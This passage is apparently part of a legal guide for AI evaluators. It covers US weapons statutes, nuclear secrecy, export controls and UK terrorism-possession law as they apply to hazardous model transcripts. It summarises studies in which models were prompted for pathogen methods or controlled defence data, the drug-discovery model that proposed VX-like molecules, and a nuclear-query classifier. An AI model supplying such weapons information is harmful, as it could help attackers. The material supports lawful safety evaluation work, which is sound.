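Read literally, the statute covered Bond, because the chemicals could kill in high enough doses and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. All nine justices nevertheless voted to set aside her conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that states normally prosecute local assaults and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to take over those prosecutions. He also relied on ordinary meaning, reasoning that nobody would call what Bond did chemical warfare, and on the statute's origin in a treaty about war and terrorism.

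Justice Scalia agreed with the result on constitutional grounds but thought the majority had rewritten a clear statute. Under the majority's approach, whether something is a chemical weapon depends on the chemical and the circumstances of its use. Scalia objected that people should not have to weigh all the circumstances to find out whether they are committing a felony. His objection matters to anyone planning laboratory work, because the majority opinion gives researchers some room to argue after they are charged but little guidance beforehand.

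*Bond* helps evaluators a little. The Court declined to treat an irritant on a door knob as a chemical weapon, so it is even less likely to treat a paragraph of text as one. But the majority relied mainly on the local nature of the crime, a neighbourhood assault, which differs from an evaluation of an AI model used across the country. It also stressed that its analysis was limited to an unusual case. The Court noted that most of the few earlier prosecutions under § 229 involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances, and even a small sample of a nerve agent would be extremely dangerous.

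### Where the peaceful-purpose clauses come from

Both sets of offences implement treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Congress borrowed that test for § 175. The treaty's test does not mention research, but Congress added "bona fide research" to the American definition in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, lists research among its permitted purposes.

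These treaties had to allow for purpose because the materials have so many lawful uses. A total ban on toxic chemicals would have closed much of the chemical industry, and a ban limited to a list would have missed every new weapon. The drafters therefore based the ban on purpose, type and quantity, so it also covers substances that nobody had invented at the time. This test protects an evaluator's honest research, but a molecule that an AI model designs can fall under the ban even if it is new.

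The treaties impose duties on governments, so a private American evaluator's concern is the statutes that implement them. The US Supreme Court said in *Bond* that the Chemical Weapons Convention is "not self-executing", meaning American courts cannot enforce it as domestic law until Congress passes a statute. Article VII of the Convention requires each country to adopt the necessary measures in accordance with its own constitution. International law does bind individuals directly in some cases, such as war crimes, but evaluating a model does not resemble any of them.

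A US prosecutor must charge 18 U.S.C. § 229 and prove its elements, and may not fill a gap in the statute with the broader wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention, for example, forbids governments to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to engage in prohibited activity. Congress kept "assist" and "induce" in § 229 but left out "encourage", so a person who merely writes approvingly about chemical weapons falls outside that part of the statute. A country that copied the whole phrase into its criminal law could reach a different result.

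The conventions also differ in how compliance is checked. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can visit member states, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. Any questions about an evaluator's biological transcript are therefore very likely to come from her own government rather than an international body.

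### When does designing a molecule become developing a weapon?

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of computation close to this line, which involved a drug-discovery model rather than a chatbot. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that later tested Apertus, had invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to a conference on how new technology could affect chemical and biological weapons. The company's model proposed new molecules and normally steered away from toxic ones, but for the conference its researchers had it look for toxicity.

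Within six hours, the model had generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known agents. The researchers did not make any of them. Their toxicity was only predicted, and a molecule predicted to be lethal may be unstable or impossible to produce.

There is an argument that the researchers' search for molecules counted as developing a chemical weapon. Section 229 lists "develop" separately from "produce", so "develop" should cover more than production, and choosing a molecule is an early stage of developing any drug. If a hostile government's chemists had run the same search for the same molecules, most people would readily say they were developing a weapon.

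The argument against treating design as development is stronger, because § 229 requires the thing developed to be a chemical weapon, which here means a toxic chemical, and the company had only 40,000 descriptions. Even if design counts as development, the researchers meant to warn an arms-control audience, which is a research purpose and arguably a protective one. No prosecution is publicly known.

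The hostile chemists in the comparison would still face criminal liability, but mainly for attempt or conspiracy, because their search would be a step towards making a weapon. Whether computational work counts as development therefore depends partly on what the person doing it plans to do next. An evaluator who plans to write a report has a good argument that she is not developing a weapon, but that argument is weaker if her project plan includes later synthesis.

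### Teaching and distributing weapons information

Section 842(p) of the U.S. Code is the offence in this group that applies to information as such. It forbids teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to do so. Weapons of mass destruction include biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The information need only pertain "in whole or in part" to making or using one, so a partial or vague answer from a model could qualify.

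The mental element is much narrower. The person must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. A careful evaluator has neither state of mind, even if she knows the file is dangerous.

The provision's scope reflects a debate that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the attack. Senator Dianne Feinstein then proposed punishing anyone who distributed instructions while intending or knowing that they would be used for a crime. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that many people in the explosives industry teach the subject legitimately. Congress dropped the proposal and asked the Justice Department for a study.

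The US Department of Justice reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find bomb-making instructions, including in legitimate reference books. It supported a new offence of distributing them, provided that anyone charged on the basis of knowledge had to know what a particular recipient intended. Senator Feinstein's first wording might have covered a publisher who felt sure that some unknown reader would eventually misuse a manual. Congress passed a version of the department's proposal in 1999, which requires the publisher to know that the recipient intends a violent crime, or to intend such a crime herself.

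The Research Service's 2003 account gives two definitions of a crime of violence, but the second, which covers felonies that carry a substantial risk of physical force, is out of date. The Supreme Court held it too vague to enforce in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). Prosecutors now have to rely on the first definition, which covers crimes that include actual, attempted or threatened force as an element.

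*Knowledge Graph Analysis of Legal Understanding and Violations in LLMs* (Jha, Salinas and Morstatter, 2025) tested whether a Llama model understood § 175, and reported that it supplied detailed methods for creating pathogens in 80% of cases. The paper reports no check by specialists, so that figure doesn't establish that the methods would work. Its appendix includes sample prompts and answers, and printing them could well count as distributing information that pertains to a weapon under § 842(p). But nothing suggests that the researchers intended an attack or knew of a reader who did, so their conduct appears to fall outside the offence.

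Jha and colleagues also describe proof of intent as essential under § 175. That is a fair description of subsection (a), but subsection (b) requires only knowing possession of a biological agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose.

### The First Amendment

Section 842(p) includes a mental element partly because the Constitution limits what Congress can prohibit. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court added that the government may not ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time". That protection comfortably covers a paper on what a model will disclose if the only objection is that a stranger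 might one day learn from it how to commit a crime.

Instructions raise harder free-speech questions than advocacy does. The Congressional Research Service describes several appeals court decisions that rejected free-speech defences when a defendant gave practical help with a specific crime. One defendant had supplied instructions to help a particular person make drugs, and others had taught members of a group to build bombs for an expected civil disorder. The Justice Department drew the same line in 1997, when it concluded that the government could seldom punish people for spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if it was dangerous, but could punish speech that formed part of a crime such as aiding or conspiracy.

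In *Humanitarian Law Project*, however, which the Court decided after that report, the speakers lost despite their peaceful aims. The First Amendment therefore does not always require Congress to make a harmful purpose part of the offence. Neither case settles whether Congress could ban publishing working weapons instructions to the world at large, whatever the publisher intended. A redacted summary would be much easier to defend than a complete recipe.

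### Attempt, conspiracy and assistance

An evaluator who asks a model for weapons instructions generally attempts one of these crimes only if they intend to commit the crime itself and take a substantial step towards it. An evaluator who asks how to grow a pathogen intends to receive an answer, which is not a crime under §§ 175, 175c or 229. Attempt is also a federal crime only where a statute provides for it, as § 175(a) does but § 175(b) does not.

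Colleagues who agree to collect and grade transcripts are not conspiring, because conspiracy requires an agreement to commit an offence and these statutes permit that work. Prompting a model is not solicitation either, because a model is not a person and federal solicitation law concerns urging another person to commit a violent crime.

Assistance is the more serious risk, because information can help a great deal. Section 175(a) punishes anyone who knowingly assists a foreign state or "any organization" to develop or hold a biological weapon. Section 229 punishes anyone who knowingly assists or induces another person "in any way" to commit the chemical offence. Someone could commit this offence without touching a chemical, by emailing a transcript to a person she knows is making a nerve agent for an attack. General federal law on aiding and abetting could also apply.

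The evaluator's protection again depends on what she knows about the recipient. The model's developer wants the transcript to fix a safeguard, so sending it there does not help anyone make a weapon. But if a stranger who has written about wanting revenge on his employer unexpectedly asks for the file, and the evaluator sends it while deliberately avoiding asking why he wants it, a prosecutor could argue that she was wilfully blind.

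### The non-profit's 40 files

The hypothetical non-profit has not committed any of the offences in the table, because it has never held a biological agent, a toxin, smallpox virus or a toxic chemical. This conclusion applies to requesting, receiving and storing outputs from both models. The developer's contract makes no difference, because these statutes do not require permission to hold text.

Sharing and reporting count as distribution of information under § 842(p), at least where a transcript explains how to make or use a weapon. The group is not liable under that provision because it did not intend a crime of violence and knew of no recipient who did. The "hazardous" label is not evidence of anyone's intent. The British and South African colleagues' nationality is irrelevant to § 842(p), although it can matter a great deal under export rules.

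Publishing the summary carries the least risk under these laws of anything the group did, provided that it really is a summary. The transcripts on nuclear weapons need a separate analysis because US secrecy and export laws restrict some information regardless of the holder's intent.

### If the group makes something

The case changes if the staff doubt that one of the chemical answers would work and hire a chemist to make a small sample. The group would then have a toxic chemical, where before it had no banned object, and its defence would have to rest on purpose, type and quantity. It would say that it intended research and made only as much as a test required. A prosecutor would ask why a six-person software group needed a lethal agent at all, when a specialist could have judged the answer on paper or the chemist could have tried a harmless proxy task. The group might still win, particularly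 with a written protocol from before the work began, but it would be relying on a jury's view of its judgment.

In addition to any criminal charge, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation of § 229, and needs to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities.

Biological work raises more problems. If a biologist synthesizes part of a pathogen, § 178 may treat that part as a biological agent. The definition does not make clear whether the part must be able to cause disease by itself or only the whole organism must. The section does not define "bona fide research", and the group would have to show that its peaceful purpose reasonably justified what it held. Evidence of outside review and suitable containment would help.

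A peaceful purpose may give a researcher no protection if the material is a select agent, meaning one on the government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under § 175b, a person who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, and the offence has no peaceful-purpose clause. The section also bars some people from possessing listed agents, including people under indictment for a serious crime and certain nationals of countries the US government has designated as supporters of terrorism. The British and South African colleagues' nationalities do not put them in that last group. If the sample were smallpox virus, possessing it would be lawful only under the Secretary's authority.

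The group would still acquire the material if it hired an outside company to do the synthesis, because the parcel would be delivered to the group. Placing the order could already be an attempt if the group has the intent that the offence requires. Transferring a select agent to someone else is also an offence if the sender has "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient lacks the required registration, so an honest failure to check could be enough.

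## US nuclear secrecy and export controls

The invented non-profit faces little risk under the federal weapons statutes but much more under secrecy and export law, because it asked about nuclear weapons and let a British and a South African colleague read the 40 hazardous transcripts. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a description of a nuclear weapon can be secret as soon as anyone creates it. Under the export rules, an American may need a government licence before showing a file to a foreign colleague, and an honest mistake can still bring a civil penalty.

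### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls nuclear information through a category called Restricted Data. The Act's definition, reproduced on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

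Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret without an official classifying it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson's essay on how the Atomic Energy Act applies to language models, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work, which made it illegal to distribute.

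Much of nuclear physics is in ordinary textbooks, so most of a chatbot's answers on the subject are probably not Restricted Data. But an outside evaluator can't easily confirm this for a particular answer, because the people who know whether an unusual design detail is both correct and still secret are generally not allowed to say.

Merely holding Restricted Data is not one of the offences in this part of the U.S. Code. The relevant ones are these:

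| Section of title 42 | Act | Mental element | Maximum penalty in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| § 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 10 years |
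| § 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| § 2277 | Communicating it to an unauthorised person, as a current or former government employee, contractor or licensee; or conspiring to communicate or receive it | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | Fine of $12,500 |

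An evaluator who asks a model nuclear questions does not violate § 2275, because she does not intend to injure the United States or help another country. Her legal risk begins when she shares an answer with someone else.

Section 2277 of the U.S. Code carries a small fine, but it applies to the people best able to judge a nuclear transcript and does not require intent to harm. If the non-profit hires a retired physicist from a government weapons laboratory as a grader, marking an answer correct may itself communicate Restricted Data, and her background would give her reason to know that. Colleagues who arranged with her beforehand to be told the result could be conspiring to receive it.

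The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under § 2280 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or not do something) against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to. If an evaluator plans to publish, the government is probably more likely to seek an injunction than to prosecute, because it can act while the information is still private and does not have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The limitation period for prosecution under §§ 2274 to 2276 is ten years. In 1990 Congress repealed a rule, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, that such a prosecution could begin only at the Attorney General's express direction.

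### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used its injunction power against *The Progressive*, a political monthly. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February the managing editor sent it to the Department of Energy and asked the department to check its technical accuracy. On 1 March the department's lawyer told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day an official offered to help them rewrite the secret parts. The editors decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued on 8 March.

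In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the editors argued that any diligent person could find the same material in public sources. Judge Warren disagreed. He found that some of the central concepts were not public, and that others had appeared in scattered places but took skill to identify as important and put together. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, but he did not think it would let someone build one at home, since the work requires a large industrial base.

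Warren's example was a mistake French physicists made in the late 1930s while working on nuclear chain reactions. They did not fully account for how neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions. The point now seems elementary, yet no nuclear physicist noticed the error for about a year. A clear explanation could help a weapons programme avoid a similar delay.

Warren's reasoning applies uncomfortably well to AI evaluation. Uplift studies measure whether a model helps people work faster and avoid failed approaches, even when each fact is available elsewhere. An evaluator who reports that a model's nuclear answer gives real uplift is making much the same finding that persuaded Warren to block the article's publication.

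Warren first proposed mediation, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. He held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating under § 2274, that the provision was not too vague to enforce, and that the danger justified an exception to the usual rule against stopping publication in advance. But the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning, and no jury considered whether the editors were guilty.

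No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information while the appeal was pending. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the magazine ran the article in November, and considers the opinion a continuing precedent for judges deciding classification disputes. It may well persuade some of them, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind any other court.

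### Does the Act cover a model's answer?

Zhang and Henderson think *Progressive* shows how courts might treat AI. Like Morland, a model could combine public facts into a correct account that nobody has published. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that this would lead to liability for communicating Restricted Data.

The argument that a model's answer can be Restricted Data is well supported. The phrase "all data" contains no exception for data that a machine produces, and Warren accepted that a new combination of known facts can qualify. Section 2274 lists "model", by which Congress presumably meant a physical model in 1954, but it also lists "information", which covers a transcript.

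Liability is harder to establish because a language model cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge a person or a company and prove the mental element. Zhang and Henderson expect the mental element to be fairly easy to prove. On their reading, Warren assumed the editors had "reason to believe" once he had found the information harmful. They suggest that a court could do the same with a developer, particularly one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models.

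I would put more weight on the two warnings that the editors received.

Energy Department officials had told them that this specific text contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A developer who warns in general terms about future models has received no such notice. Warren did not explain which facts he relied on to decide the point, so Zhang and Henderson's reading remains possible.

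The Supreme Court's decision in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) also favours a narrower reading. It concerned very similar words in the Espionage Act, which punishes obtaining defence information with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to the advantage of a foreign nation. The Court held that those words required bad faith. If § 2274(b) also requires bad faith, an evaluator who reports a dangerous answer to the developer so that the developer can block it has a strong defence. Her defence would be weaker if she published the answer in full, since any foreign government could then read it.

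Zhang and Henderson's summary of the Act also overstates the risk of receiving Restricted Data. They mention "reason to believe" alongside communicating, receiving and tampering, but § 2275 punishes acquisition only if the person has the harmful intent. The difference matters to evaluators because they mostly receive answers.

Their most ambitious suggestion is that if an open-weight model's parameters contain nuclear secrets that users can retrieve, the parameters themselves might be born secret. The non-profit's downloaded model would then be a legal problem before anyone asked it a question, and passing on a copy could be a communication of Restricted Data. No court has considered this argument, and it would be difficult to apply because a fact that a model has learned is usually spread across many parameters that also do other things.

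Zhang and Henderson also say that the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws) and may therefore displace state rules on nuclear risks from AI. But Section 2279 of the U.S. Code is at least a partial savings clause, since it says the secrecy offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Whether that includes state law is debatable. Because other laws still apply, an evaluator's transcript can be lawful under the Act and still require an export licence.

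### Letting the government ask the questions

Anthropic has dealt with the secrecy problem by having government specialists do the nuclear testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing the company's Claude models since April. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings.

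According to Anthropic, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators after a year of testing, to help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations, and tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones.

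In real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East, which a later review step recognised as harmless. It also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported these results itself, and the preliminary test was small.

The arrangement fits the law because people with clearances asked the dangerous questions in a secure setting, and Anthropic received something it could lawfully keep. It helps independent evaluators much less. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which could help other developers build similar filters. A six-person non-profit would still need the NNSA to agree to work with it, and the agency has no duty to agree.

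### The two export regimes

Chemical and biological transcripts have no equivalent of Restricted Data, so four Americans could generally read them together without an export licence. Sharing them with the two foreign colleagues could require one under two sets of regulations, which Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) describe in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. The information, called "technology" in the EAR, includes unpublished methods for producing listed pathogens and toxins such as Nipah virus and ricin.

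The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Their term for controlled information is "technical data", meaning information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. The United States Munitions List, which sets out those articles, includes chemical warfare agents and biological agents designed or modified for military use.

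The EAR and the ITAR both cover deemed exports to foreign nationals inside the United States, but they identify the person's country differently. The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person has held. A colleague with US permanent residence is not a foreign person under either regime, but the non-profit's two colleagues do not have that status.

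The EAR are more lenient towards allies. Certain biological technology can go without a licence to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their controls on chemical and biological weapons. The group includes the United Kingdom but not South Africa. License Exception GOV also allows some releases to foreign government bodies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation. It might cover a report to a British government laboratory, but it would not cover one to a British citizen who works for a private group.

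The ITAR require authorisation for almost every release of technical data to a foreign person. They have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exclude controlled information about biological agents. An evaluator might therefore need permission to discuss a military anthrax method with a British expert, though some information about producing an ordinary pathogen would need no licence.

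The Energy Department's "Part 810" regulations also control the transfer of certain civilian nuclear technology, including transfers to foreign nationals in the United States. A Commerce Department licence does not satisfy those regulations or give anyone permission to receive Restricted Data.

### Do models produce controlled information?

The Law Reform Institute, a US non-profit where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether AI models would produce technical data controlled under the ITAR. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the institute asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence article, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. An expert who had previously helped DDTC decide which items fall under its rules assessed the answers.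 Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

The test was a proof of concept and does not show how often models do this. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide, which was prudent but prevents outsiders from checking the expert's judgment. The categories may not have included chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The result still undermines the assumption that anything a public chatbot will readily tell anyone must be free of export controls.

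Both regimes exclude information that is already public. The EAR exclude "published" information, which includes material on websites open to all, if people are free to pass it on. The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", but only if it became public through a channel the regulations list, such as bookshops or libraries. Both also have exclusions for fundamental research, broadly meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These exclusions will usually apply if a model simply repeats a textbook.

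Just Security gives three reasons why the exclusions for published information may not apply to a new answer. A model can combine or extend scattered facts into something that no source contains. Some of its training data may meet the EAR test for published information but not the narrower ITAR one. And an answer to one user's prompt is not published merely because anyone could have asked for it, since the model gives that text to one person. The argument is persuasive for a detailed new protocol. It is weaker for a paraphrase, because the rules control information and rewording a source adds no new information.

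The non-profit acts responsibly by publishing a summary and keeping the 40 transcripts private, but this weakens its argument that the EAR does not apply to them. It cannot call the transcripts published, and it may struggle to describe them as research results that it would ordinarily share. Posting them all online would strengthen its argument, but would do exactly what the rules are meant to prevent. It could also break the ITAR, since the State Department has taken the position that releasing controlled technical data to the public itself needs authorisation.

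### Honest mistakes and wilful breaches

An evaluator can owe a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if she did not know the information was controlled. Just Security describes the standard as strict liability and adds that a developer would not automatically escape liability just because a user had tricked the model into answering.

Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, which after *Bryan* generally means that the evaluator knew her conduct was unlawful. If she showed a file to a colleague without ever having heard of deemed exports, she should not be guilty of a crime. But once a lawyer has told her that a file probably needs a licence, sharing it anyway starts to look wilful.

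The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same maximums for the ITAR. Civil maximums rise with inflation. In 2025 they were about $374,000 per violation under the EAR and $1.27 million under the main ITAR provision, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Actual penalties are often far lower, and the agencies that enforce these rules give credit to people who report their own violations.

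The exporter is not always obvious. Just Security argues that if a foreign user asks a closed model for controlled information, the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access. The article does not cover open-weight models, but by the same reasoning the non-profit would be the exporter when its South African colleague questions the model on the non-profit's servers, since the non-profit controls access and no other company is involved.

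### Services that "may assist or benefit" weapons work

A separate part of the EAR restricts what US persons do, whether or not they export anything. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that US persons may not support the development, production or use of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons without a licence. Support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. The rule applies even if all the information is public, so the exclusions for published material do not exempt such support.

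Under this rule, "US person" includes anyone in the United States, so the British and South African colleagues are US persons, though they remain foreign persons under the deemed export rule. "Knowledge" includes wilful blindness and awareness of a high probability.

Suppose an American evaluator gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not count as assisting in the design of a weapon, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. Their reading is sound, since the rule concerns assistance to weapons work and an ordinary evaluation involves no weapons project.

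They still want BIS to confirm it, with good reason. The EAR define "development" to include every stage before serial production, including design research and design concepts. An official reading that literally could call a detailed weapon design "development" even if nobody meant to build it. The official would then have to explain how the evaluator's service benefits a weapon the evaluator is trying to prevent. That case would be weak, but a small group may not want to pay a lawyer to argue against it.

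According to CSET, export controls do not or could not cover activity that takes place wholly inside the United States and involves no foreign persons. That might protect a team made up only of Americans. The non-profit could not rely on it, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rule as applying to weapons work in the United States as well as abroad. BIS can also tell a person that a particular activity could support a prohibited use. An evaluator who received such a notice would have to stop until she had a licence, even if she thought the agency had misunderstood her work.

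### Requests for clearer rules

In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for BIS and DDTC to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Lehane, 2025). Failing that, OpenAI asked the agencies to confirm that companies do not need authorisation. OpenAI wanted companies to be able to test with vetted staff without waiting for individual licences.

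The request would help large developers most. It refers to US companies and does not mention independent evaluators, so a non-profit could not assume that the resulting authorisation would include it. It would also leave part of the nuclear problem unsolved, because neither BIS nor DDTC can authorise anyone to receive Restricted Data. In the same submission, Lehane asked the Justice Department for immunity for companies that test models for child-safety risks. He did not request it for weapons testing, which is consistent with licensing being the more immediate obstacle to weapons testing.

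In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking both agencies for guidance on how to license evaluations, faster decisions, and a narrow export exception. They also see some value in the existing controls, because a developer may be responsible for the export if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, and so has a reason to test the model before release. Evaluators should check both agencies' current guidance, since a single notice could make this description out of date.

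### The non-profit's 80 releases

The non-profit showed 40 transcripts to each of two foreign nationals, which makes 80 possible deemed exports. Whether each disclosure was a deemed export depends on what the transcript contains and who read it.

| Content of the transcript | Release to the British colleague | Release to the South African colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Information that meets the relevant public exclusion | No licence | No licence |
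| Unpublished production methods for a pathogen or toxin listed under the EAR | Often no licence, because the United Kingdom is in the Australia Group | Probably a BIS licence |
| Technical data on a military biological agent under the ITAR | DDTC authorisation | DDTC authorisation |
| Technical data on a chemical warfare agent under the ITAR | Assume DDTC authorisation unless a specialist confirms an exemption | DDTC authorisation |
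| Nuclear weapon design that is Restricted Data | An export licence alone is not enough | An export licence alone is not enough |

If all 40 transcripts only repeated public information, the group would need no licences. If all 40 contained EAR-controlled biological methods that can go to Britain freely, the 40 releases to the South African colleague would each need a licence. If all 40 contained ITAR technical data on biological agents, all 80 releases would need one. A real set would be a mixture, and the "hazardous" label wouldn't show which transcripts need a licence, because the graders were judging danger and the regulations use their own lists.

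Sorting the files properly takes a specialist. Just Security estimates that deciding whether information is controlled typically takes hours. At three hours a file, the 40 transcripts would take one person 120 hours, or three working weeks. The two foreign colleagues should not see the files until that work is finished.

The group would not have to make 80 applications, because each agency can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years under one licence. But a first approval can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, and developers often want an evaluation finished within weeks. The non-profit set its own timetable and could have waited, but a contractor testing a model shortly before its release might have to leave out its foreign experts. Applying early would help, but the application has to specify the information, and an evaluator does not yet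 know what the model will return. She would probably have to describe it by subject, such as production methods for a named group of toxins.

The non-profit has already shared the files, and a licence granted now would not make those releases lawful. If all 80 releases needed ITAR authorisation and DDTC counted each as a separate violation, the maximum civil penalty at 2025 rates would be about $102 million. The maximum for 40 EAR violations would be about $15 million. Penalties near those figures are unlikely for a small group's honest mistake, but the group needs legal advice on whether to report what happened.

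Sending the 40 transcripts to the closed model's developer may also be an export. If the developer is abroad, it is an ordinary export. If the developer is an American company, the transfer is domestic, but the company may employ foreign nationals, and letting any of them open a controlled file could be another deemed export. Companies that handle such material often use a technology control plan, which sets out who may open which files and requires access logs and staff training in the rules. The non-profit could adopt a simple plan by keeping new transcripts that no one has classified yet in a folder that only its four American staff can open.

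## Offences of possessing dangerous information in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

In the United Kingdom, keeping a hazardous transcript can itself be a serious crime, whereas the American statutes mostly let an evaluator keep one and restrict what she makes from it or whom she shows it to. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* applies to information that would help a terrorist, even if the person holding it has no connection with terrorism. An evaluator's main defence is that she had a reasonable excuse, which a jury may have to judge.

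### What section 58 covers

A person commits the offence by collecting or recording information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism", by possessing a document or record that contains it, or by viewing or otherwise accessing such a document or record over the internet. Electronic records count. In 2019, Parliament added the provision on viewing and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years in prison.

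The information has to be of practical help. In *R v K*, the Court of Appeal held that a document which merely encourages terrorism falls outside the section (New Law Journal, 2008). *Criminalising Terrorist Material Online* (McIntyre, 2024) quotes an example in which information on explosives qualifies, even though a bank robber might also want it, but a train timetable does not. A chatbot's summary of how nerve agents affect the body is probably more like the timetable, but a workable production method clearly qualifies. If an answer sounds expert but would fail in practice, the evaluator can argue that it would not help anyone, though that argument is hard to make once her own specialists have graded the answer as accurate.

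The viewing offence matters for chatbots because a conversation may leave no file on the user's computer. The Home Office's circular *004/2019* (2019) explains that the older wording did not clearly cover someone who streamed a video or read a web page without saving it. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual report as the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, Hall (2025) assessed whether existing law can deal with generative AI. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that a suitable chatbot could "dispense with the need to download online instructional material", though he thought it unclear how much current systems would help terrorists in practice.

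McIntyre calls viewing a "one click" offence and notes that the government's original bill required three viewings. He also quotes an official explanation that the viewer does not have to control the computer. A colleague who reads an answer on someone else's screen could therefore commit the offence.

An evaluator who questions a closed model over the internet views its answer, and if she saves the transcript she also records and possesses it. If she runs the model on her own machine, she may avoid the viewing offence, but not the recording and possession offences. If the model refuses, her request might still be an attempt to collect the information. Section 58 does not name sending a transcript to a colleague as an offence, but the colleague then possesses a copy. The Terrorism Act 2006 separately makes it an offence to distribute terrorist publications if the person intends to encourage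 or assist terrorism, or is reckless about doing so.

### Two prisoners' excuses

The leading case on section 58 is *R v G* and *R v J*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided together in March 2009. According to the case note *Regina v G; Regina v J*, G was in prison when he collected information, drew diagrams and prepared plans to bomb a local army centre. He had paranoid schizophrenia and said he had done it to upset the prison officers. J had digital files on terrorist training. He later took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, and *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011) gives his explanation, which was partly that he had been researching military training because he was thinking of joining the army in Gambia.

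The Lords held that the prosecution must prove three things about possession:
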